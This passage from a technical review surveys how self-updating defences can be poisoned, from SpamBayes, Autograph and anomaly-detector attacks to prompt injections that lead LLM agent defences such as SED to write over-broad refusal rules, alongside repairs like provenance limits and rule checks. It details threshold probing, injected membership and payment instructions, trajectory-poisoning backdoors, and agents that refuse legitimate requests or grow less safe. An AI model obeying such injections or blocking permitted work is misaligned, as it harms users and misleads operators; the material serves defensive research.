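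Operators often use several guards, and results proved for one learner don't always hold for several. Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can nearly always secure at least the Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two learners, in which the attacker gets less than that value. An extra learning guard might therefore make an attack harder, but the example doesn't show that this happens in real systems.

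The mechanism behind Deng and colleagues' attack probably does carry over. Any layer that relies heavily on long-run totals will be slow to return to a defence with a bad record, and an attacker who can create that record can choose when to exploit it. An operator can test for this by replaying attacks in long blocks, each using a single attack method, and measuring losses separately for the rounds in which the layer used each filter.

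### What each update gives away

The attacker needs to know the layer's state to carry out any of these plans, and visible responses help reveal it. Suppose an attacker can produce requests with known detector scores between 0 and 1, and the layer blocks everything above a hidden threshold. Each response can halve the range in which the threshold might lie, so seven requests are enough to locate it within 0.01. If the threshold moves after an attack, a second search reveals how far it moved, and therefore how strongly the layer reacts to that kind of evidence.

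Adding randomness to the answers slows this search but can disrupt legitimate use. If the layer reversed 20% of its decisions at random, each answer would carry about 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, so the attacker would need roughly 3.6 times as many requests. The layer would also block one in five of the legitimate requests it now allows. Drawing the threshold at random from a narrow band, such as 0.15 to 0.25, is much less disruptive because it affects only borderline requests. An attacker can still find the middle of the band by trying many times, so the operator also needs to limit repeated attempts.

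Another approach is to delay updates, so that the attacker must wait longer to benefit from misleading the layer. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, analyse this for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and values each later round at γ times the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. An attacker might discount the future in this way because it expects to lose access eventually. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the layer can't react to an action for D rounds, the future benefit of a misleading action is at most

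> γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

A self-interested attacker will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round to mislead the layer. Reducing the limit to about 0.1 takes a delay of 44 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 688 rounds when γ = 0.99.

The layer then has to learn from older information, using a method that tolerates small lies. The simplest design runs D copies of such a method in turn, which can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the regret by releasing information in batches. For security games with n targets, their regret bound grows roughly as n · (log T + 1/(1 − γ)), so the attacker's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the operator doesn't know γ, the layer can run several copies with increasingly long delays and combine what they learn, but the attacker's patience then multiplies the regret again.

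A delay also gives a new attack D rounds before the general defence responds. The operator can reduce this risk by ending the suspicious session at once and delaying only changes that affect later sessions, but the attacker still learns something from seeing the session end. The required delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so delay works poorly against a patient group that values next year's fraud almost as much as today's.

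## What did earlier learning filters show about poisoned evidence?

Researchers began poisoning learning filters in the 2000s, starting with worm detectors and spam filters. Many of these experiments used real software or real traffic, so they provide more concrete evidence than the games in which an attacker imitates another type. In most of the experiments, the attacker could only send inputs, as any chatbot user can.

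### Correct labels, wrong lesson

SpamBayes is an email filter that had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. It sorts mail into spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) and "unsure", and learns from labelled examples. For each word w, it calculates

> P(w) = share of spam containing w / (share of spam containing w + share of ham containing w)

This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. SpamBayes then moves the result towards a prior guess x:

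> f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails containing the word, and s is the weight of the prior, much like the starting values of a Beta distribution. To score a whole email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest with a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

> H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))
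>
> S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))
>
> email score = (1 + H − S) / 2

Here χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of words. H is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and S is close to 1 when they look like ham. A score above 0.9 means spam, a score of 0.15 or less means ham, and anything in between is classed as unsure. The method treats each word as independent evidence, like the layer that multiplied the odds by 12 for every flag.

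*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an attacker could make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these emails are spam, but it also learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam.

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. The word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam emails and 100 of the legitimate ones, so its score is 0.09 if we ignore the prior. After the filter learns from 101 attack emails that contain the word, the score is 0.52, and SpamBayes ignores it. A rarer word, found in 2 spam and 20 legitimate emails, also starts at 0.09 but rises to 0.83 after the same attack. Each word is scored separately, so one attack email can distort the scores of thousands of words.

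Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. When 1% of the training emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings people use in real emails.

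The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training data. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack emails were 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. By word count, the attacker supplied about 86% of the training data. An operator who limits how many items each sender can contribute should therefore also limit how much a single item can change the defence.

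A second attack targeted a single email. A contractor who wanted to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid, for instance, might send spam containing the rival's name and products. With 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email could change its classification in 60% of cases, though the test covered only 20 target emails. This attack needs far fewer words than the dictionary version and doesn't affect most other mail.

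### Checking a lesson before accepting it

Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter on 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on 50 other emails. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new email if training on that email causes too many extra mistakes.

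RONI caught every dictionary email in a test with seven versions of the attack, and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. On average, each dictionary email caused the filter to lose at least 6.8 correct decisions about legitimate mail, while each ordinary spam email caused it to lose at most 4.4. An attacker who knew about RONI could try shorter word lists that do less damage per email, but the researchers did not test this.

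RONI failed against the attack that targeted a single email. That email had not arrived yet, so testing on the 50 emails did not reveal the harm. Any defence that checks new rules against past legitimate traffic has the same weakness.

The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 to suit the poisoned scores. SpamBayes then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. Users would have had to sort through the spam themselves.

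An availability attack makes a defence block legitimate use. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) had described another one two years earlier. It targeted systems that write their own rules for blocking worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. One such system, Autograph, looks for patterns in traffic from suspicious machines and blocks any traffic that matches them. As Nelson and colleagues describe the attack, a machine first behaves in a way that Autograph flags as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. Autograph writes a rule against that traffic, and the rule also blocks real users.

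In a follow-up the next year, Chung and Mok argued that comparing every new rule with a stored collection of normal traffic doesn't fix the underlying problem. They presented two attacks that this check can't stop when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Autograph is a closer precedent than SpamBayes for SED's over-broad rule because it turns a few suspicious events into a rule that applies to everyone.

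### Moving the idea of normal over several weeks

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags everything else, so poisoning can make it accept an attack instead of blocking legitimate use. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector for Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and it raised an alarm when too much traffic didn't fit them.

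The attacker planned a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. In the week before, it added junk traffic to the route it would use, mostly when that route was already busy. This made large swings on the route look normal. The detector originally missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

Adding the junk traffic gradually worked better still. When the attacker increased it by 5% each week, an attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) calls this strategy Boiling Frog. The detector removes anomalies from its data before learning from the rest, but it identifies them with the model it learned the week before. Once one week's junk has passed as normal, slightly more can pass the next week.

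Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. As a remedy, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. Among the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 500 raises the mean from 3 to 102 but leaves the median at 3. They also changed the alarm threshold to allow for larger errors in normal traffic.

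They report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector, while moderate amounts of junk data brought the original close to random guessing. Without poisoning, the new detector performed almost as well as the original. But a median only resists an attacker who supplies a minority of the data, and the operator of a public chatbot may not know how many accounts belong to one person.

### How far an attacker can drag an average

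*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates exactly how much poisoning a simpler detector can withstand. The detector represents each web request as a point and keeps the average of past requests, called the centroid. It flags any request more than a distance r from the centroid and learns from all the others. RiskGate's profile of an agent's normal behaviour is based on a similar idea.

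The attacker wants to move the centroid until a harmful request falls within the accepted distance, r. The best way is to send requests that lie in the direction of the harmful one and only just pass. If the detector has k points in memory, including the new one, each such request moves the centroid by r/k.

Suppose the detector starts with n points and keeps everything. Its memory grows with each attack request, so each moves the centroid less than the one before. Measured in units of r, the total shift after i requests is

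> 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n · (e^D − 1) requests to achieve a shift of D, and this minimum grows exponentially with D. Two of the SpamBayes researchers had reached a similar conclusion in 2006.

If the detector keeps only n points and drops an old one whenever it adds a new one, each attack request counts for 1/n, however many came before. After i attack requests, the total shift is i/n. In the simplest version, which removes an average point each time, this is the same as a forgetting factor of 1 − 1/n.

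| Shift (in units of r) | Attack requests needed if the detector keeps everything | Attack requests needed with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Keeping all past data makes it much harder for an attacker to shift a detector a long way, but barely harder to shift it a short way. Kloft and Laskov found that the 20 real web-server exploits they examined lay only 0.06 to 0.18 units outside the accepted region. Unlimited memory would have increased the work needed to get those exploits accepted by about 10% at most. It would also have made the detector slow to adjust to real changes in traffic, and the detector is updated to make those adjustments.

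Both calculations assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. In practice legitimate requests keep arriving and pull the centroid back. If the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic and the centroid has already moved by D, then on average each new request changes D by

> [ν − (1 − ν) · D] / n

The first term is the attacker's push and the second is the pull from legitimate users, which gets stronger as the centroid moves away from them. The two balance when

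> D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centroid by about 0.053 on average, however long the attack continues. With 20%, the limit is 0.25. The window size n affects only how quickly the centroid reaches that limit. The same limit would apply to a detector that kept all its data, though the centroid would approach it more and more slowly. Limiting the attacker's share of traffic therefore guarantees a bound on the average shift, which a long memory alone can't do.

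Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web traffic from a German research institute. The attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, and less than 10% for five of the 20 exploits. For one exploit, the formula predicted that the attacker would need 15.2%. In a simulation, that attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all legitimate requests. If the centroid moves far enough to exclude some of them, the pull from legitimate users weakens and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring false alarms for this reason. When more than a fraction α of legitimate requests trigger an alarm, the operator restores an earlier state and stops updating. The limit on the average shift is then

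> [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 5% of the traffic and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so a strict cap on false alarms preserves almost all of the guarantee. But to enforce the cap, the operator needs a reliable way to tell which alarms are false.

These limits also depend on geometry. The detector never learns from a request further than r from the centroid, so no single request can move the centroid by more than r/n. SpamBayes has no such limit, since one email can change the scores of 90,000 words. If a single episode can produce a rule that applies to every user, a policy memory has no such limit either, and restricting the attacker to 5% of the episodes would not by itself limit the damage.

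### Changing the feedback

EXP3 is a bandit learner, so it receives only the reward of the filter it chose. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) examined what happens if an attacker can alter that reward before it reaches the learner. They studied stochastic problems, where each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution.

They found that an attacker can control the learner's choices with a total amount of manipulation that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million would raise that logarithm by half. The attack needs so little manipulation because a good learner quickly stops using options that look bad. To promote a weak filter, the attacker lowers the recorded rewards of the better ones. As the learner chooses those less often, the attacker has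 fewer results to falsify.

Later work made the attack look even easier. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the required manipulation to the order of the square root of log T for learners that use UCB, the family of methods that RiskGate's threshold selection belongs to. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) describes an attack that leaves the rewards alone and changes which option the system actually uses, so the learner credits the result to the wrong option. This attack also needs only logarithmic effort. The paper proposes a learner that resists it, with regret that grows no faster than the larger of log T and A, where A is an upper limit on the attacker's total effort that the operator of a deployed system would have to find in advance.

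Methods built for hostile sequences, such as EXP3, don't solve the problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker who changes the rewards can make such learners choose the attacker's preferred option in nearly every round. Their regret bounds still hold, but only for the rewards the learner receives. If those rewards are false, the layer can have low regret by that measure while using the worst filter available.

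RiskGate gives old rewards less weight, so it would probably keep retrying the better options. The attacker would then have to keep falsifying their results, and the layer would recover soon after the attacker stopped. Forgetting may therefore help against this attack, although it made the centroid easier to move.

### Inputs that change the verdict on other inputs

Some computer vision models adapt to new conditions, such as fog, while in use, which is called test-time adaptation. Most methods change the model's weights, so they count as retraining, but a defence layer could share one of their weaknesses. The model adjusts to each batch of images as a whole, so the result for one image can depend on the others.

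Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that a small set of manipulated images can change a model's predictions for unaltered images in the same batch. The remedies they explored included starting from a model trained to resist attacks and estimating the batch's statistics in a way that extreme values can't dominate, similar to ANTIDOTE's use of the median.

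A defence layer would have the same problem if it judged each request relative to recent traffic. Suppose it flags requests whose risk score is at least 0.3 above the average of the last ten. It flags a request scoring 0.6 when the average is 0.2. If an attacker first sends several requests scoring 0.9, the average rises and the same request passes, even if another user sends it.

Researchers have since disagreed about how realistic these attacks are. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) objects that earlier work often let the attacker see the model's current weights, though an attacker is unlikely to see weights that change constantly. It also argues that every query, including harmless ones, should count towards the attacker's budget. Under these rules, attacks may well be harder than the early results suggested.

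Attacks have also become harder to notice. The earlier ones caused errors widely or across a whole class of images, which an operator might spot. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes one designed to cause errors only on images containing a chosen trigger, while other predictions look normal. Monitoring average accuracy would probably miss it, just as RONI missed the attack on a single email.

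### What the attacker had to control

These attacks required different kinds of access, which affects how far the results apply to a modern defence layer.

| Target | What the attacker controlled | Where the learning signal came from |
|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | The text of some emails | Correct spam labels |
| Autograph | Traffic from one machine | Autograph's own suspicion of that machine |
| PCA and centroid detectors | Some of the traffic | The detector, which treated whatever it accepted as normal |
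| Bandit learners | Rewards, or which option the system used | Rewards, which the attacker could falsify or cause the learner to credit to the wrong option |
| Test-time adaptation | Some images in the stream | The unlabelled images themselves |

None of the attackers had to change a label directly. More accurate labels would not have protected SpamBayes, because every attack email really was spam. Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker who could get its emails labelled as legitimate might do more harm by making the filter deliver spam. The two anomaly detectors in effect labelled their own data, so an attacker could influence the labels just by keeping its data inside the accepted range.

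The bandit attacks require the most access. Jun and colleagues considered large systems that send rewards between several computers, where an intruder might alter them in transit. An ordinary chatbot user has no such access. But when the feedback comes from a language-model judge, the record it evaluates includes the attacker's own words. If those words can cause the judge to label a successful attack harmless, the attacker can falsify the reward just by sending inputs.

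## Can today's self-updating defences be turned against their users?

In November 2026, Noor and Jiang published an experiment on SED showing that an attacker can turn a defence against its users without falsifying any label. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in content that an agent reads in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, and the agent obeyed. SED's judge correctly labelled the episode harmful. SED should have learned to ignore requests for membership changes that come from untrusted content, but it wrote a broader rule that also stopped the agent from making such changes for its own users. This is an availability attack, like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

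### What one attack did to 50 legitimate requests

The agent ran on Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged the episodes and wrote the rules. Noor and Jiang compared a clean memory with a poisoned one. Both had learned from one ordinary prompt injection, and the poisoned memory had also learned from the membership attack. They froze each memory, then gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people and four unrelated tasks. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

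The agent completed all 50 membership tasks with the clean memory and 18 with the poisoned memory. With the poisoned memory, it refused at least one legitimate request in every run. It completed all the unrelated tasks in both conditions. The original attack, which had succeeded in all six trials without SED, failed in all 60 trials with the poisoned memory.

The 0 successful attacks in 60 trials don't show that SED had learned to recognise the injection, because a rule against all membership changes would produce the same result. An operator who tracked only the attack success rate would have thought SED was working perfectly. General tests of usefulness could also miss the problem, because the damage was confined to one kind of task.

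Noor and Jiang ran a second batch to test repairs, with a new set of poisoned memories for comparison. With these memories, the agent completed 52% of the membership tasks, compared with 36% in the first batch. They attribute the gap to the hosted models, whose answers varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (24–50% for the first batch and 38–65% for the second). These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the five tasks in a run share one memory and tend to fail together. The agent refused legitimate requests in all 20 poisoned runs, so the existence of the effect is much more certain than its size.

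However, all 20 runs used the same attack and the same five tasks, so they show that SED fails reliably in this case, but not how often other attacks would produce overly broad rules. The study is a preprint about one defence, with one model writing the rules, and no independent team seems to have repeated it yet.

Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule, so the attacker needed to succeed only once. As the agent handled more harmless requests, its success rate on the membership tasks recovered to roughly 60–65%, but it still had trouble adding several people at once. SED never deleted the rule, so an operator can't count on ordinary use to remove a bad one.

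### When the agent resists the attack

SED learns nothing from an injection that the agent ignores. To find out which agents were vulnerable, Noor and Jiang tried a membership attack in Slack and a payment attack in a simulated bank, with eight trials of each. Nemotron followed the injection in 15 of the 16 trials and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in 13. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never followed it. Noor and Jiang did not run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through the same test, but they also describe it as resistant, citing 0 successes in 16 trials of a separate banking test.

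The poisoning also worked on gpt-oss-120b, though less consistently, because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

A newer model therefore seems to offer some protection, but the tests were too small to show how much. Zero successes in eight trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 30%. The injections were also fixed in advance, while a determined attacker would adapt them and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 attempts.

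Jailbreaks may still work on a model that resists injections, as they sometimes did on Kimi K3 in Le and colleagues' tests. SED also learns from jailbreaks, so a malicious user might be able to plant an overly broad rule by jailbreaking the agent directly, if SED shares its rules among users. Noor and Jiang did not test this attack.

An attacker can mislead some learning agents without any injection. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve ordinary tasks and write themselves general lessons from past cases. The attacker supplied correct solutions to unusual problems, with warnings of severe consequences if the agent used another method. The agents turned these special cases into general rules, and GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics fell from 91.4% to 40.3%.

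Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. GPT-5.4 fell further than GPT-4o on mathematics, from 98.9% to 28.6%. On medical questions it fell less, from 93.1% to 69.4%, while GPT-4o fell from 87.1% to 42.9%. The two models also ran in different agent software. Nothing harmful happens in these cases, so SED should not learn from them, but the study shows that a model can generalise too far from entirely correct examples.

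### Five attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, and all five attempts failed.

- They tried to get the attacker's instructions copied into a stored rule. SED described the attack in general terms and left the instructions out.
- They added extra memories to push a useful rule out of the search results. SED ranks rules by relevance, so the useful rule stayed near the top.
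- They added related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe general one. It kept or strengthened the protective rule instead.
- They put forged evidence into tool results, such as fake audit logs, claiming that a harmful action had taken place. The judge was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They split a harmful outcome into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

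The forged evidence matters most as a test of the main attack's limits. If false claims of harm could fool the judge, an attacker could poison SED even when the agent ignored every injection. But the judge apparently based its verdicts on the agent's actions, not on claims in the text.

Ten cases are too few to rule out an occasional weakness. Also, none of the five attacks used text in the record to try to make the judge classify a successful attack as harmless. If that worked, SED wouldn't learn about the attack at all.

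### Learning from false alarms

SED can also write harmful rules when nobody is attacking it, which Noor and Jiang call self-poisoning. In controlled tests with legitimate requests, the judge sometimes labelled an episode harmful because it involved a sensitive action, such as adding a colleague from the same company, summarising a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it, or updating a field in a record. These episodes then went through the same process as real attacks and could produce restrictive rules.

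They did not measure how often this happens, and the agent with the clean memory still completed all 50 membership tasks. Le and colleagues had also seen it happen in their AgentHarm tests, but they did not estimate its frequency in normal use either.

Even a low error rate could matter, because false alarms make up a larger share of the episodes SED learns from as the defence improves. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 episodes, of which 100 are attacks, and 10 of the attacks succeed. If the judge catches all 10 but also mislabels 0.5% of the 9,900 legitimate episodes, SED learns from about 60 episodes, of which about 50 are false alarms. If the defence improves until only one attack succeeds, false alarms make up about 50 of the 51 episodes.

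*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports a related problem on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. With an empty memory, the system refused no more of these prompts than the unprotected model did. After it had learned rules from four families of attack, it refused 9.6%. The paper attributes the extra refusals to the system's attack classifier, which misread harmless phrases such as "kill a process", rather than to the growth of the memory. But the same classifier caused no extra refusals when the memory was empty, so the stored rules must have contributed.

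### Two ways to narrow the rules

Noor and Jiang tested two fixes that apply when SED writes a rule. The first borrows Membrane's benign twins and gives SED's synthesizer a matched example of a legitimate membership change along with the attack. A person has to choose that example.

The second repair is an automatic check for over-broad rules. A model writes eight legitimate requests that the new rule might block. Ordinary code then checks whether the rule restricts adding people or granting access without considering where the request came from, and a model checks whether the rule would block the eight requests. If either check finds a problem, the synthesizer has up to two attempts to narrow the rule, which must still detect the original attack.

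| Memory | Membership tasks completed, Nemotron | Membership tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, matched benign example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, automatic check | 88% | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 100% |

Both repairs helped with both models, and the original attack still failed in all 60 trials of every condition. Neither repair was clearly better, because they differed by only three tasks out of 50 on Nemotron and the order was reversed on gpt-oss-120b.

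The gpt-oss-120b figures also need some caution, because it is unclear how many trials they are based on. Noor and Jiang say they counted only two tasks for this model because it failed some of the others even without SED. Ten runs of two tasks would give 20 trials, but 44% and 72% of 20 aren't whole numbers.

Neither repair restored full use, partly because of incomplete coverage. A single benign example shows SED only one kind of legitimate request. Nemotron completed the task of adding several people at once in three of ten runs with the matched example, compared with eight of ten with the automatic check. The check probably did better because the requests it generated included adding several people. But it left one rule too broad after both attempts to narrow it. Of the other 24 rules it examined, 15 were acceptable from the start and it successfully narrowed nine.

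The other reason is that the agent sometimes refused legitimate requests that the rule allowed. Rewriting the rule can't fix this, because the mistake happens when the agent applies it.

How well a defence works may also depend on the model that applies its rules. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different defence, a guard that learns from pairs of harmful and benign tasks before deployment and then stays frozen. Each of its decision rules includes the conditions under which it does not apply, so that one attack doesn't lead to a broad refusal. Man and colleagues gave the same rules to three guard models. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 87.6% of AgentDojo's benign tasks without a guard, and the same share when Sonnet 4.5 or GLM-5 applied the rules. When the smaller Qwen3-32B applied them, the agent completed 75.3%. Qwen3-32B might have blocked some of the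 additional failed tasks even without the rules, but the result suggests that carefully limited rules are not enough if the guard model can't apply them well.

The automatic check may also work less well on other kinds of tasks. It looks specifically for rules about adding people and granting access, which is what the test tasks involved, so an operator worried about payments or file sharing would have to adapt and retest it.

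### Poisoning Membrane

Choi and colleagues tested poisoning on Membrane, whose cells already contain conditions for allowing requests. The attacker passed off harmful requests as safe in one test, to make the guard more lenient, and safe requests as harmful in the other, to make it block legitimate use. The attacker either controlled the feedback that Membrane learned from or wrote cells directly into its memory. The table shows the results on HarmBench at a 20% poisoning rate.

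| Memory | Harmful passed off as safe: attack success | Harmful passed off as safe: false refusals | Safe passed off as harmful: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.1% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Poisoned through feedback | 2.5% | 9.2% | 15.4% |
| Poisoned by direct writing | 2.1% | 7.5% | 32.1% |
| Direct writing, unvetted cells given little weight | 2.1% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Noor and Jiang cite the rise in attack success from 2.1% to 2.5% alongside the rise in false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. Both increases match Choi and colleagues' results, but they come from separate tests with different clean baselines. If each test used 240 prompts, which would fit the percentages, poisoning through feedback led to one more successful attack, which could easily be chance, and 11 more false refusals. False refusals also rose when the attacker was trying to make the guard more lenient.

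Membrane limited the damage partly because it rarely retrieved the poisoned cells. When it did retrieve them, its relevance filter removed 33% to 40% of the ones that had entered through feedback. The guard also treats the remaining cells as background information rather than instructions.

Membrane and SED were tested on different kinds of requests, so the results don't show that Membrane is many times safer. Noor and Jiang chose legitimate tasks that closely resembled their attack, while Choi and colleagues used chat requests without tools. At a poisoning rate of 10%, feedback attacks caused no increase in false refusals in the test designed to produce them. But at a rate of 20%, the attacker who could write directly to the memory roughly tripled false refusals, so controlling who can write to it matters a great deal.

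Giving unvetted cells a tenth of the normal weight prevented almost all of the damage, because Membrane then never retrieved the planted cells. But this weighting would probably also keep Membrane from using genuine new lessons until someone had vetted them, which would sacrifice much of the speed that makes inference-time updates attractive.

### Attacks that weaken protection

In experiments, poisoning SED and Membrane mainly made them too strict. This is unsurprising for SED, because a mistaken refusal rule is more likely to block a legitimate request than to let an attack through.

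Narrower rules give attackers a new opportunity, because every exception is a condition they can try to meet. In an example from Man and colleagues, a guard tells an agent that a payment recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, and an attacker who reads this message forges a second record. Noor and Jiang tested their repaired rules only against the original attack, so they did not show whether a new attack could exploit the exceptions. Similarly, Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the guard's prompt and writes cells that exploit its conditions for allowing requests.

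Attacks on agents that learn to perform tasks, rather than to defend themselves, show that poisoned lessons can cause harmful actions as well as refusals. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) used ordinary queries to teach such an agent a hidden rule that takes effect only under a condition the attacker chose. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) started from successful tasks in which a behaviour was appropriate and led the agent to repeat it where it was harmful. A defence that learns when to allow an action could have a similar weakness, but neither study tested one.

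Task agents can become less safe without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent refused 45% fewer harmful instructions after accumulating memories of its past work, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that attack success rose even when every stored experience came from a harmless task, and no model returned to its original level of safety. If an operator gives an agent both a task memory and a learning defence, the agent may therefore become more willing to do harmful things while the defence becomes more likely to block harmless ones.

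There is direct evidence that poisoning can make defences that retrain their weights either too strict or too lenient. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of a safety classifier's training data and made it block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request or, in a separate attack, miss up to 96% of harmful requests. This result may not carry over to a store of written rules, but it is a good reason not to assume that poisoning can only make a defence too strict.

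The risk could be greater when many customers share one set of rules. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a defence that writes its own protective skills and can exchange them between deployments through a cloud service. The paper acknowledges that an attacker posing as an ordinary participant could submit fabricated attacks or compromised skills, causing false alarms or letting attacks through in other deployments. The researchers tested attackers who tried to evade the skills, but analysed this poisoning threat without experiments.

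## How can an operator limit the damage and check that updating helps?

An operator can make poisoning harder, even in a shared rule store such as CAITLYN's, by limiting how much the defence can learn from any one source.

### Limiting what one source can teach

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies a learner that chooses among options, such as filters, when an attacker falsifies some of the rewards. It measures the interference by the total corruption C, the sum of the largest change to any reward in each round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker falsifies 100 results, C is at most 100.

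Lykouris and colleagues' method runs several learners side by side and sends each request to one of them at random. Each learner gets about half as many requests as the one before, so the seventh handles about one in 128. If the total corruption, C, is 100 units, less than one unit reaches the seventh learner on average. When that learner rules out a filter, all the learners that get more requests must drop it too, so an attacker who has misled them can't keep a bad filter in use for long. Regret then grows in proportion to C, and the operator doesn't need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that this proportional growth is unavoidable for any learner that is close to optimal when nobody interferes.

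The protection is slow, however, because the seventh learner receives only about 78 of every 10,000 requests, or roughly ten for each of eight filters. The guarantee also assumes that honest rewards come from fixed distributions, which is doubtful when attackers change their methods. If an attacker can falsify 1% of all results, C grows with traffic, so the regret per request may never approach zero.

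Capping how many results each source can contribute limits C, the number that come from the attacker. If each account can contribute at most five results and the attacker controls 20 accounts, C can't exceed 100, however long the attack lasts. The cap also discards honest evidence. If one large customer supplies 4,000 of 10,000 episodes and the cap is 500, the layer ignores 3,500 of that customer's episodes and learns more slowly.

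The operator can require similar evidence from several unrelated accounts before the layer writes a rule to a policy memory. Counting episodes isn't enough, since SED wrote its over-broad rule after a single attack. Ming and colleagues describe software at Sangfor that groups unusual conversations by meaning and sends a group to the security team only when it contains at least 30 conversations. An isolated trick can't trigger an update this way, but a real attack can go unnoticed until it has appeared 30 times, unless a customer reports it first.

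These limits depend on knowing where the evidence came from. A provenance record stores the account, document or tool result behind each lesson, so the operator can give doubtful sources less weight and later remove every lesson drawn from one of them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that such records can be wrong from the start. A user may paste in a stranger's text, which then counts as the user's own, and one system they reviewed treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted is safer, though the layer will then ignore some good evidence.

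### Testing a rule before it takes effect

When an attack gets past CAITLYN's existing detectors, a language model proposes a new one. Ordinary code accepts the new detector only if it catches every example of the attack and flags at most one of five harmless samples. Another filter then removes detectors that are too broad.

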